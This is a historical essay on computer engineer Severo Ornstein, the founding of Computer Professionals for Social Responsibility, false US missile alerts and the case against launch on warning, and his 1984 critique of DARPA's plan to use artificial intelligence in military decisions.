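# Severo Ornstein's warnings on computer reliability, military AI and nuclear war

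## Ornstein's career and the founding of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Severo Ornstein (born 1930) is an American computer engineer who worked on early air-defence, laboratory and network computers, and who warned in the 1980s against trusting computers with decisions that might start or steer a nuclear war. In 1981, while working at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, he began a discussion that grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Much of its members' criticism concerned nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit orders to nuclear forces. Members doubted the missile-warning computers, the Pentagon's hopes for artificial intelligence in battle, and the software needed for President Reagan's planned missile shield.

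Nearly all the evidence for how Ornstein came to these doubts is his own recollection. O'Neill (1990), in *An Interview with Severo Ornstein*, questioned him for a history of DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research (called ARPA in some periods). His memoir, *Computing in the Middle Ages*, appeared in 2002, and *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (Damer and Weber, 2015) covered the same subjects when he was 85. The three accounts differ in small ways. Ornstein thought his own history of computing was probably distorted, and in the memoir he compares it to a map that a college friend drew of the view from a fire lookout after spending a summer there, with the nearby hills enormous and everything distant squeezed into the margins.

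### Air defence at Lincoln Laboratory

Ornstein came to computing from geology. He was interpreting oil-survey records in Pittsburgh when a fellow rock climber, Howard Briscoe, taught him to write programs on paper for a computer hundreds of miles away at MIT. In the summer of 1955 he joined Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT ran for the Air Force, and worked on SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a system of computers that would track aircraft and direct interceptors towards hostile ones. It was called "semi-automatic" because Air Force operators worked with the computer from consoles. The prototype's program had about 100,000 instructions, and Ornstein told Damer and Weber that people at the time could hardly conceive of a program that size working.

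Ornstein's first job was to define "crosstelling". SAGE divided the country into sectors and sub-sectors, each sub-sector with its own computer centre. When an aircraft crossed a boundary, one centre had to hand over the tracking of the aircraft and the control of any interceptors to the next. Operators had arranged this by telephone under the old manual system. Ornstein, who by his own account knew nothing about air defence, had to specify exactly what the computers should send each other over lines that carried 1,000 bits a second.

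He wrote a specification, which states what a program is supposed to do and is the standard for judging whether it is correct. Air Force officers reviewed it and taught him about air defence, while he and his colleagues taught them what a computer could and could not do. A programmer from another organisation then turned the document into code. This is the version in the memoir and the 2015 interview; in 1990 he remembered writing code himself as well. Ornstein tells the episode as comedy, but it involved a serious difficulty. Even a program that followed his document perfectly could be no better than a novice's grasp of air defence, as corrected by officers who were themselves learning what computers did.

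Small things went wrong too. A janitor's broom struck an emergency switch and cut the power to the entire prototype centre, after which technicians recessed the buttons throughout the machine. Briscoe, who was writing the manual on radar input, could not proofread his own pages because they were secret and his clearance had lapsed. The machine also had a red light that warned of data overflow. In a story Ornstein admits may be apocryphal, a general asked a young operator to explain his job, and the operator said that when the red light came on, he pressed a button and it went off.

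Ornstein believed that SAGE would have failed completely if an enemy had jammed its radars. His experiments on tracking aircraft through noisy radar data gave him some basis for this opinion, but it was never tested because no attack came.

### The laboratory computer and the network

When a large part of Lincoln Laboratory split off to form the MITRE Corporation, which would continue the air defence work, Ornstein stayed behind because he did not want to become, in effect, a civilian employee of the Air Force. He still did military work, writing programs for a radar experiment on missiles re-entering the atmosphere and working on a simulation of undersea sound for finding submarines. He then moved to the TX-2 group, named after an experimental transistor computer designed by Wesley Clark, and began to learn hardware.

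Clark's next machine was the LINC, a small 1962 computer that one researcher could operate and a laboratory might afford, at around $25,000. Clark meant it for research on the nervous system, which pleased Ornstein, who had disliked being part of what he called the growing military-industrial complex. The group shipped LINCs to medical researchers as kits, partly because there was no maintenance service and the buyers would have to repair the machines themselves. Clark tested the first working console by dropping it onto the table from a height of about six inches, and it broke.

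In 1967 Ornstein joined Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which won the contract to build the Interface Message Processors (IMPs) for DARPA's network, the ARPANET. An IMP was a small computer that connected a site's main computer to the telephone lines and passed messages along, much as a router does now. Ornstein was in charge of the special hardware. Reliability was important because each IMP also had to forward traffic meant for other sites, so BBN chose a toughened version of an established computer, the Honeywell 516. At one conference, Honeywell hung one from the ceiling and provided a sledgehammer for visitors to hit it with.

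The sledgehammer did not reveal the most important fault. Every few days an IMP crashed, each time with different symptoms. Ornstein had encountered the cause years earlier on another project, and Ben Barker, a former student of his, now suspected it here. The computer acts on the ticks of an internal clock, but a signal from a telephone line can arrive at any moment. The machine therefore records the signal in a flip-flop, a circuit that settles into one of two states, and reads the flip-flop at a later tick. If the signal arrives at the wrong instant, the flip-flop may still be balanced between its two states, like a pencil on its point, when the machine reads it. This can make a computer with no other faults behave erratically.

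Barker built a circuit that provoked the condition far more often than normal use would. The engineers could then see a faint trace of the undecided signal on an oscilloscope in a darkened room, and Honeywell finally believed them. They fixed the problem by having the machine wait one more tick before reading. Ornstein explained to Damer and Weber that waiting makes the failure extremely rare but cannot eliminate it, because no fixed delay is certain to be long enough. He stressed to O'Neill that BBN's 516 bore serial number 500, which the team had taken as a sign of maturity, but the flaw had stayed hidden because nobody had previously driven the computer's input so hard.

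### The watchdog timer and the Pluribus

The engineers gave the IMP a watchdog timer to recover from stalls whose cause they could not foresee. The timer counts down towards zero, and a program that is running normally resets it at regular intervals before it gets there. If the program halts or gets stuck, the count runs out and the timer restarts the computer from scratch. This works whatever caused the stall, and nobody has to be present. However, the timer detects only the absence of a reset, so it does not stop a program that resets it on time while producing wrong answers.

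Ornstein led the design of BBN's later machine, the Pluribus, which the firm wanted primarily as a faster IMP. It was a multiprocessor, a computer made of many small processors working on the same job. The processors, bought from Lockheed, filled several racks, along with the memories they shared. They checked one another, and if one failed, others took over its work. The machine was meant to keep running if an engineer removed any single element, provided that only one thing failed at a time.

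A British visitor who doubted the Pluribus's reliability walked along the row of racks, switching each power supply off and on again. The machine stopped, and he declared his point proved, but about a minute later it was running again. The designers had not promised that it would recover from disturbances to one rack after another, so the anecdote is good evidence that the recovery methods worked. A network can tolerate a minute's outage, but some other systems cannot. Spare processors protect against a broken processor but offer little help against a mistake in the program or data that all of them use. Ornstein told O'Neill that in the early days only the programmer Will Crowther understood the Pluribus code.

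Along with these successes, Ornstein had a story about a wrong telephone number. BBN had extended the network so that people could reach it by telephone from simple terminals, and then became responsible for the telephone lines. A computer tested them by dialling each number in a table. One line repeatedly seemed faulty, so the staff listened in. They heard the computer dial, a man say hello, the computer beep, and the man say it was "you again" before he hung up. Somebody had put a private number in the table.

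Every component in that chain was working. A watchdog timer would not have detected a problem, and the computer would have dialled the same man again after a restart. Adding processors would not have helped, because they would have shared the same wrong table. People discovered the error because they grew curious and listened, and because the man at the other end was merely annoyed. Ornstein commented that at least it had not brought down an aeroplane.

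He also drew a more general lesson from the ARPANET, telling O'Neill that many computer systems failed because their designers saw too many possibilities and would not rule any out. The BBN team accepted limits, such as a maximum of 63 host computers, to have something they could get right, and rewrote the code when the network outgrew it.

By the mid-1970s the work at BBN was becoming more military, and in 1976 Ornstein left for PARC. There he and Edward McCreight led the construction of the Dorado, a powerful personal computer. Ornstein predicted that a prototype would take two years. Colleagues thought this far too pessimistic, but it proved about right. In 1980 he and a student, John Maxwell, used the Dorado for Mockingbird, a program that helped a composer turn keyboard playing into a written score. Ornstein had seen others fail to make computers infer such things unaided, so he and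 Maxwell gave the musician tools for correcting the score and left the hard judgements to the musician.

### The message at PARC

Accounts of CPSR's beginning give dates from 1980 to 1983, each marking a different event. The alarm that moved Ornstein to act dates from Reagan's election in November 1980 and the months that followed. In October 1981 he sent a message over PARC's internal network and opened a discussion list. He connects the message with remarks by Alexander Haig, then Secretary of State, whom he misremembers as Secretary of Defense. The group settled on its name in 1982 and incorporated in 1983.

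Ornstein had opposed the Vietnam War and had once teased his superior at BBN by threatening to pin an anti-war badge on a colonel. But in all his years in laboratories, colleagues had rarely discussed politics at work, and he told Damer and Weber that sending the message took some nerve. He wrote that he was worried about nuclear war and asked what others thought. Replies came almost at once. Some people shared his fear, while others told him that he had no business raising the subject at work or that the country had to be strong. Those who agreed with him began to talk among themselves.

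Ornstein did not want to found an organisation at first because he expected overhead and wasted effort. He told O'Neill that he changed his mind partly because computing had close ties to the arms race. He also thought the public saw computer people as wizards of a sort, much as it saw doctors and priests, and might listen to them where it would not listen to a shoe salesman. The founders borrowed the structure and most of the name of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an organisation of American doctors who campaigned against nuclear war.

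They disagreed over whether to argue against nuclear weapons on moral grounds or confine CPSR to technical judgements about what computers could do. Ornstein's remark about wizards supports the technical side, since an engineer has no more authority than a shoe salesman on whether a nuclear war would be wrong. But his own motive was personal. He thought that leaders who did not understand what they were talking about were going to kill him, his children and his grandchildren.

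### Military money

The military had paid for much of Ornstein's career, an obvious objection to him as a critic, and he did not deny it. The network had seemed benign enough to him, and he spoke warmly of the DARPA office that funded it. In his day working researchers ran the office and, he thought, spent its money well, though he believed its quality had since declined. He objected to the arrangement as a whole, because research with many civilian uses had to take on a military flavour before taxpayers would support it. He would have preferred a reorganised National Science Foundation, the government's civilian science agency, to pay instead.

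Gary Chapman, a former Green Beret whom CPSR hired as its executive director, pressed for the same change. In 2015 Ornstein still thought Chapman was right, but he also gave Damer and Weber the best reason it had not happened, which was that Congress would fund better bombing but not computers in general. Without that money, he said, the field would have developed much more slowly. It is not clear that a civilian agency could have financed the ARPANET. Ornstein says less about the principle in his memoir, though he notes that government money allowed Lincoln Laboratory to experiment with machines of its own design when few other places could afford to.

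### CPSR after its founding

Ornstein retired from PARC in 1983. He and his wife, the computer scientist Laura Gould, had planned to live in Europe, but they stayed because nobody else was ready to run CPSR. He served as chairman for several years. At its peak the organisation had about 3,100 members, and by 1990 it was spending nearly a third of a million dollars a year, with money from foundations and individual supporters. In 1991 CPSR gave Ornstein and Gould its Norbert Wiener Award.

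After the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, nuclear war seemed a less immediate danger, and CPSR turned increasingly to civil liberties. Ornstein thought the end of the Cold War was the main thing that undid the organisation, but he also doubted its design. He told Damer and Weber that copying the physicians may have been a mistake, because doctors are everywhere, whereas the computer researchers of the 1980s clustered around Boston and the San Francisco Bay. He wondered whom a national organisation was supposed to recruit in Montana or Idaho.

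Ornstein liked to think that CPSR had helped to limit the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme, but he suspected that the programme's cost and failed experiments had done far more. CPSR was still active when he wrote this in 2002, and it dissolved in 2013.

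## False missile alerts and the case against launch on warning

On at least three days in the two years before Ornstein sent his message round PARC, the American missile-warning system falsely reported Soviet attacks. These false alerts became some of CPSR's most concrete evidence. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked with CPSR, made the fullest use of them. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) thanked Ornstein among the members who had helped him, but the argument is Borning's own. He argued mainly against launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles because sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed.

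### From sensor to president

Launch on warning depends on how many minutes each step of a warning takes. Barbara Marsh, a naval officer, worked this out in her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985). In the system she described, a satellite first detected the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor. A computer at a ground station then estimated the launch point and direction and sent a message to the command posts. The main ones were NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) near Omaha, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; and the Pentagon, which had a backup site in Maryland.

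Some minutes later, a radar detects the missile itself. Because the first sensor responds to heat and the radar responds to solid objects, a natural event that causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other. Engineers call this double check dual phenomenology.

Officers conferred at each stage of an alert. A duty officer at any of the command posts could call a missile display conference, and NORAD's staff would ring the sensor site to check whether it had detected the same thing. If it had, NORAD's commander called a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers, and SAC could ready its bombers. The commander then stated high or low confidence in the warning. Only the last stage, the missile attack conference, included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

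Marsh's estimates, in minutes, are as follows. They leave out the conferences, which she thought would take about a minute each if nobody disagreed.

| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite report gives launch point and direction | 2 after launch | 2 after launch |
| Computers label the launch a threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar confirms it | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
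| NORAD's commander gives an assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Impact | 30 | 12 |
| Time left for the president if launch orders take 3 minutes | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |
| Time left if launch orders take 6 minutes | 14 to 18 | 0 |

Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic for the launch orders, because crews who received a real one would be shocked and confused. Borning, less optimistic about the radars, allowed up to 15 minutes for the northern ones to detect a land-based missile, which would take at least another five minutes from the president's decision time. If a submarine fired from close to the coast, a president who waited for radar confirmation might have no time to decide.

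### The training tape and the failed chip

Shortly before nine in the morning on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Maryland site showed a massive Soviet strike aimed at American nuclear forces and their command centres. Officers convened a threat assessment conference. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, crews in the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, the whole interceptor force went on alert, and at least ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard.

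The reported attack was simulated data from a tape made for tests and training. Someone had loaded the tape into a NORAD computer that was connected by mistake to the live warning system. The simulation was designed to look realistic, and the command posts' screens all showed the same false data, so their agreement did not confirm an attack. Officers discovered the error by checking the raw satellite data and asking the radar stations, which had detected nothing. The alert lasted six minutes. The Defense Department later built a separate facility for training.

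The next failure came at 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles. Forden writes that at one point the number of missiles went from two to zero to 200.

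SAC's duty controller sent about 100 B-52 crews to their aircraft with orders to start the engines. Missile crews went to a higher state of alert, and in Hawaii the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Meanwhile, the senior duty officers at the three centres were talking to each other. They had good reason to doubt the warning, because NORAD saw nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were receiving different information. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds.

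NORAD left the equipment unchanged, hoping the fault would recur, and on 6 June it did. SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers eventually traced the fault to a single chip in a computer that passed NORAD's results to the other centres. To show that the lines were working, this computer constantly sent test messages in the same form as attack warnings, with the number of missiles set to zero. When the chip failed, random digits began to replace the zero. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because the fault affected only outgoing messages.

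Borning, who took most of these details from a Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, considered the episode a design error as well as a hardware failure. The messages had none of the standard checks for corrupted data, such as an extra digit calculated from the others. These checks were routine in commercial computing, and the Air Force could add them. A critic could fairly take the 1980 alerts as evidence of a badly built system rather than of a limit on what computers can do.

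NORAD's own figures, which Marsh obtained, show how often officers had to judge a warning:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

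Over seven years, officers met 999 times to consider a possible threat and took the matter further six times. Two researchers, Sennott and Crissey, had counted every such meeting as a false alarm and concluded that the danger was growing. Marsh objected that the rise had ordinary causes, including more sensitive sensors, more Soviet test launches and new rules about when to confer. Her objection seems right, but the absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980 also needs careful interpretation. By then, NORAD's staff would probably have checked for an internal fault first if the sensor site saw nothing, so the same malfunction might no longer have led to such a conference.

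### The moon over Greenland

A better chip and a separate training centre would have prevented the alerts of 1979 and 1980. Borning thought mistakes in the specification were harder to deal with, and gave the example of an alert on 5 October 1960. The new warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a large Soviet missile attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. Nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should respond to what it detected.

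A program can have no programming errors and still raise a false alert. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program is correct, but the proof only shows that the program meets its specification. If the specification omits the moon, a correct program will omit it too. Borning suggested that "proof of relative consistency" would be a more accurate name for such a proof.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a PARC researcher and a founder of CPSR, stated the idea in general terms in *Limits of Correctness* (1985). A computer acts on a model of the world, and every model must leave things out to be usable. A proof can show that a program fits the model but not that the model fits the world, because the world is not a formal description that can be put into a proof. Ornstein had this kind of difficulty with crosstelling at Lincoln Laboratory, where Air Force officers were on hand to correct him.

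A British group, Computing and Social Responsibility, also built its case around the moonrise. Thompson's *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, written with the group, gives the example of a billing program that subtracts the units paid for from the units used and demands payment for the difference. Sooner or later it will send somebody a bill for £0.00. The arithmetic is right, but the designers forgot about customers who owe nothing. They can apologise and fix the program, and after a few such corrections it will work well enough. A system that launches missiles can't be corrected by trial and error in this way. Testing it with simulated attacks is a poor substitute, because the people who write the simulation leave out the same things they left out of the specification.

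Engineers did learn about the moon, and Borning accepted that routine operation would quickly reveal such problems. But a warning system also has to work during a crisis, with both sides' forces on alert, and nobody can stage a series of crises to look for errors. Borning also quoted an estimate that between 20 and 50 per cent of corrections to a program introduce a new mistake.

Borning drew a more modest conclusion than the British group. Thompson wrote that reliable automatic launch on warning was impossible and would remain so for ever. Borning argued that the reliability of a warning system was too doubtful to risk a nuclear war on it, but he did not try to prove that the system would fail. His weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough reason to oppose launch on warning.

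### Backups and shared mistakes

Engineers protect a system against failure by duplicating its parts, as Ornstein had done with the Pluribus. Borning described cases where this was not enough. The first space shuttle carried four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different program. Using four main computers meant that they had to be kept in step with each other. A correction to an earlier timing fault created a 1 in 67 chance that they would be out of step when switched on, and this delayed the launch at the last minute. In October 1980 the ARPANET, which its designers had meant to survive the loss of any one machine, collapsed completely after an unusual hardware fault. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, a fire in one tray of cables disabled many safety systems that were supposed to be independent.

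Independence matters because of how an alert ought to be read. Here is an illustration with assumed rates. Suppose that real attacks come at an average rate of *a* per year and false alerts at a rate of *f*, and that the system never misses a real attack. The chance that a given alert is real is then

*a* / (*a* + *f*).

Suppose a real attack happens once a century on average, so that *a* is 0.01, and a serious false alert happens once a year, the average Marsh calculated from NORAD's six false alerts in six years. The chance that an alert is real is then 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1 per cent. If a crisis made an attack ten times as likely, the chance would still be only about 9 per cent.

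False alerts become much rarer if a second type of sensor must agree. Marsh assumed that a false alarm might last for the 30 minutes of a missile's flight, and that two would have to overlap for the three minutes needed to launch. The second must therefore begin within 27 minutes of the first. If false alarms arrive at random once a year, the chance of this is 27 in 525,600, the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. Unrelated false alarms would coincide roughly once in 19,500 years. At that rate, the formula gives a probability of more than 99 per cent that a confirmed alert is real.

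This is a strong argument for dual phenomenology, but it depends on the two types of sensor producing false alerts independently, which Marsh assumed in order to do the calculation. If one false alert in every hundred has a cause that triggers both types of sensor, or corrupts the data from both, confirmed false alerts occur about once a century. That is as often as real attacks, so the chance that a confirmed alert is real drops to about a half. Nobody knew the true proportion, and Borning cited Browns Ferry as his reason for distrusting very small probabilities that engineers had calculated this way.

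Marsh used "launch on warning" only for launching missiles when one type of sensor indicated an attack, and "launch under attack" for launching when two types did. She considered launch on warning much more dangerous and believed launch under attack was American policy. Both count as launch on warning here because both mean launching before any incoming warhead has landed.

### The case for keeping the option

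Defenders of the warning system could point out that people had caught every error. Borning agreed that the United States had come nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980, and thought an isolated computer fault was probably not a main risk of nuclear war. Marsh stressed that the computers that reported attacks were separate from those that controlled launches, and that there were experienced staff at every step between them.

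Launch on warning also had a military rationale. Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to threaten American ones in their silos. A first strike might look worthwhile if the Soviet Union believed that the United States would wait for the explosions before launching, but it would gain little if the silos were already empty. General Ellis of SAC told Congress that launch on warning had to remain an option because an enemy could never be certain that it would not be used. The threat might deter an attack even if no president would ever carry it out.

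The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a safer version of launch on warning, for use only if American submarines became vulnerable. About 50 missiles would launch unarmed and receive a coded order to arm themselves in flight. Garwin calculated that stray signals were extremely unlikely to match the code. Borning replied that the calculation was correct but addressed the wrong danger, since the system could send a genuine code in response to a false warning. Garwin's plan also relied on satellites alone, without the radar check. Soviet officers who saw 50 missiles approaching could not have known that the warheads were unarmed.

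Borning's main answer was that launch on warning would take away the few minutes that officers had in 1979 and 1980 to compare screens, telephone the radar stations and notice that the numbers made no sense. In 1960, by Thompson's account, the Canadian air marshal in command took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the Thule warning was false, which is longer than a submarine-launched missile takes to arrive. Switching the policy on only during a crisis would mean relying on a doubtful system when caution mattered most.

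Officers expect a computer fault in peacetime, but a crisis would change how they read their screens. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Russian fleet on the move. Together the reports looked like the start of a war, but the jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. By the 1980s each side could also watch the other's forces go on alert, and might respond in kind. After the June 1980 alert, a Pentagon official declined to answer a reporter's question about this danger.

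The United States could instead wait, because submarines at sea could survive a first strike. Borning cited a proposal by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, that the country hold back any retaliation for 24 hours, which would remove the need to trust a warning. Borning acknowledged that the president might lose the ability to send orders before the 24 hours were up. Blair also testified that American forces were geared to launch on warning, whatever the declared policy, because the military doubted that it could absorb an attack and then respond.

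Borning could find no record of Soviet false alerts, but one had occurred in September 1983, when sunlight reflected from high clouds led a new Soviet satellite system to report several launches from American missile fields. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, did not pass the alert on, reasoning that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He was right, but Forden points out that the same reflection could have produced a report of hundreds. The case supports both sides, since a person caught the error, but partly because the false report was implausible. Forden also notes, as CPSR's argument tends not to, that satellite and radar data allowed officers to stand down in the American alerts.

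### Johnson's lawsuit

Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, was alarmed by the arrival of American cruise missiles in his home town. In February 1984, with CPSR's advice and endorsement, he sued Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, over launch on warning. Neumann (1985), in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, published part of the complaint. In it, Johnson argued that neither the president nor anyone else would have enough time to exercise competent judgement, so machines would effectively make the decision. If so, a computer error could start a war that the Constitution allows only Congress to declare, and the president would not really be in command of the armed forces.

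The complaint went further than the technical evidence. Marsh's figures leave a president a little time, some 14 to 21 minutes, in a land-based attack. They support Johnson's claim much better for submarine-launched missiles. The case had reached an appeal hearing by August 1985, and a suit on the subject was before the federal court in San Francisco when Borning's article appeared.

### Human control since the Cold War

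Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on the safety of complex systems for some 40 years, instead attributes the good record mainly to conservative engineering. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, notes that designers used simple mechanical devices, not software, in the mechanisms that prevent a bomb from going off by accident. She also cites the shuttle's software, one of Borning's cautionary examples, as proof that careful teams can write very reliable programs. The two judgements are compatible because the fault Borning described delayed a launch, while Leveson was speaking of errors in flight.

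Leveson agrees with him about specifications. She describes a Navy pilot who, following a test plan, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to choose another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the way of the dummy, so the software fired a live one, though no part had failed. Leveson wants the same conservatism in future nuclear command and control, with as little software as possible and no artificial intelligence, because engineers cannot establish that it is trustworthy enough.

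Governments have made narrower promises. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision itself. The Lima statement resembles what CPSR wanted, but it would not have prevented the alerts of 1979 and 1980, when people controlled the decision and the warning system gave them false information. The 2022 commitment also covers the information a president receives, but it does not give anyone more time to check it.

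## The 1984 article against artificial intelligence in military decisions

In 1979 and 1980, warning computers reported attacks and officers judged whether to believe the reports. On 28 October 1983 DARPA published *Strategic Computing*, a plan for computers that would do some of this judging. It marked the start of the Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI), a programme to develop machine intelligence and apply it to military tasks, which DARPA estimated would cost $600 million in its first five years. A year later Ornstein and two colleagues criticised the plan in an article, arguing that an AI system, like any other computer system, may act inappropriately in a situation nobody anticipated, and so should not make decisions that could have devastating consequences.

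### DARPA's plan

DARPA wanted machines that could interpret camera images, understand speech and ordinary English, and plan. Expert systems, programs that reason from rules taken from human specialists, were to do much of the planning. In 1983 an average expert system had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA chose three applications that would need far more.

| Application | Rules needed | Speed needed |
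|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | About 6,500 for navigation | 7,000 rules a second |
| Pilot's associate | Several thousand just to monitor the basic flight systems | Perhaps 100 times what existing technology allowed |
| Battle management for a carrier group | About 20,000 | 10 billion instructions a second |

The land vehicle was a robot scout for the Army. It would plan a cross-country route of up to 50 kilometres, drive it at up to 60 kilometres an hour, avoid obstacles and report what it found. The pilot's associate would take spoken commands, look for early signs of malfunction and carry out routine tasks, acting on its own where the pilot had arranged this beforehand. The battle management system would rank the enemy's possible intentions by likelihood, propose courses of action, simulate their outcomes and explain its reasoning. Once the commander chose one, the system would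 write the operation plan and send it out.

DARPA justified the programme mainly by the unpredictability of war, citing a radar that was meant to track aircraft automatically through any manoeuvre. In a recent conflict the enemy, who owned the same model, sent aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of the group until it had lost them all. The fix was logically simple, but programmers had to write it back home and fly it out to the radar sites, which took several days. DARPA thought an expert system would adapt more easily, because people could change its rules quickly.

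The plan also briefly discusses nuclear weapons. DARPA thought a defence against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that it would probably depend almost completely on automated systems, even though the situation would be very complex and unpredictable. This was an extreme example of what DARPA said worried commanders, which was how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war. None of the three applications was meant to control nuclear weapons, although DARPA expected much of the battle management technology to be useful for missile defence.

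### The argument of Ornstein, Smith and Suchman

Ornstein wrote his reply, "Strategic Computing", with Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC. It appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1984. They also made their case in "The 'Strategic Computing Plan': An Assessment", which appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, in February 1985 and was reprinted that year in the magazine *Computers and People*. They objected to relying more on automated decisions in critical military situations. They did not oppose military projects as such, and they accepted that AI was an important new technology.

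The 1984 article began with three changes in warfare. Weapons had become more powerful, so mistakes did more harm. Planning had moved further from the fighting, in both time and distance, so commanders depended on large, complicated systems to relay information and orders. War had also become faster, so a miscalculation could have enormous effects before anyone could stop it. Technology had caused all of these changes, and DARPA was now proposing more technology as the solution.

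As Ornstein and his colleagues paraphrased it, DARPA argued that fast battles make commanders rely on computers, but existing computers cannot handle uncertainty, so commanders have to fall back on people. Because people cannot cope with the complexity without computers, DARPA concluded that the country needs much better ones. Ornstein and his colleagues replied that needing such computers is no evidence that anyone can build them, and that every computer system, with or without AI, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations. They cited the false alarms caused by the moonrise, the failed chip and the training tape, and noted that people with judgement and common sense had so far always had time to step in.

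The article explains why it would be hard to give machines common sense, as DARPA proposed to do. Someone who gives a friend directions to their house does not mention fallen trees, flat tyres or road accidents. The friend will deal with these by drawing on a lifetime of experience, and neither of them could list in advance what the friend might need to know. Most people do not notice that they are using such knowledge. An expert system has only what somebody thought to write down, and the three judged that the expert systems of the day had less common sense than a small child.

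The radar is a good test of this argument. An expert system controlling it might have had rules for sharp turns, decoys and gaps in the signal, but none for a group that splits in four. The system would still have applied the rules it had, and it could have lost the aircraft just as the real radar did. DARPA was right that new rules would be quicker to install than a new program. But somebody must first notice the trick and understand it, so the faster repair helps only in later raids, and a nuclear war may have only one.

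Ornstein and his colleagues quoted the passage on missile defence as proof that DARPA meant to automate the control of strategic weapons. They read too much into it, since DARPA was describing a system for shooting down missiles and presented the need for automation as a difficulty. They had better evidence from a Senate hearing in April 1984, where officials including DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, said that a laser defence might have to fire before the White House could decide. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. Cooper replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

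Cooper's remark shows the confidence that worried the three, but it is poor evidence of DARPA's intentions. Roland and Shiman interviewed many of the people involved for *Strategic Computing* (2002), their history of the programme, and found that Cooper himself distrusted the missile shield. When he made the remark, he was defending the president's policy to hostile senators and losing his temper.

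### People fail too

People also misjudge unfamiliar situations, so it seems unfair to reject a machine for doing the same without comparing the two. Ornstein and his colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that there might be no way to decide reliably in such circumstances, "with computers or with humans." They wanted governments to avoid creating situations that demanded a split-second decision, whether from a computer or a president, and called this a political problem that no technology would solve.

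This is a consistent position, but it offers little help to a government that has failed to solve the political problem and still has to decide quickly. The comparison then depends on how often unfamiliar situations arise. Here is an illustration with assumed error rates:

| | Familiar situation | Unfamiliar situation |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 5% | 30% |
| Machine | 1% | 60% |

If *q* is the share of situations that are unfamiliar, the machine makes fewer errors overall when

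0.04 × (1 − *q*) > 0.30 × *q*,

which means when *q* is below about 12 per cent. If an error in an unfamiliar situation does ten times as much damage, the machine is the better choice only when *q* is below about 1.3 per cent. A machine could therefore do better than people in every routine exercise and still be the wrong choice for a crisis. Nobody can fill in the real numbers for nuclear crises, which have been few and very different from one another. The comparative test is fair, but it cannot be run on the cases that matter most, and DARPA had offered no other reason to trust a machine with them.

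### How computer scientists and the Pentagon responded

Most computer scientists welcomed SCI. According to Roland and Shiman, an important reason was that its budget was new money, so no existing project lost funding. Many researchers doubted DARPA's promises but regarded the exaggeration as DARPA's problem. CPSR led the opposition. Its members feared that the robot scout would soon become a robot tank, and asked who would program it to recognise friendly troops or children in its path. Ornstein, speaking for himself, said AI had been "full of false promises and hype."

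The three applications were partly a way to sell the programme. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and conceived the programme, wanted to develop the general technology and see what uses emerged. Cooper insisted on concrete products because he did not think Congress or the armed services would pay for anything else. Ornstein and his colleagues were therefore, to some extent, criticising sales claims, but Congress had funded the programme those claims described, and they had themselves complained that researchers seeking funds tend to exaggerate. CPSR's opposition improved the programme's reputation in the Pentagon, where officers also saw walking war machines in the plan and liked the idea.

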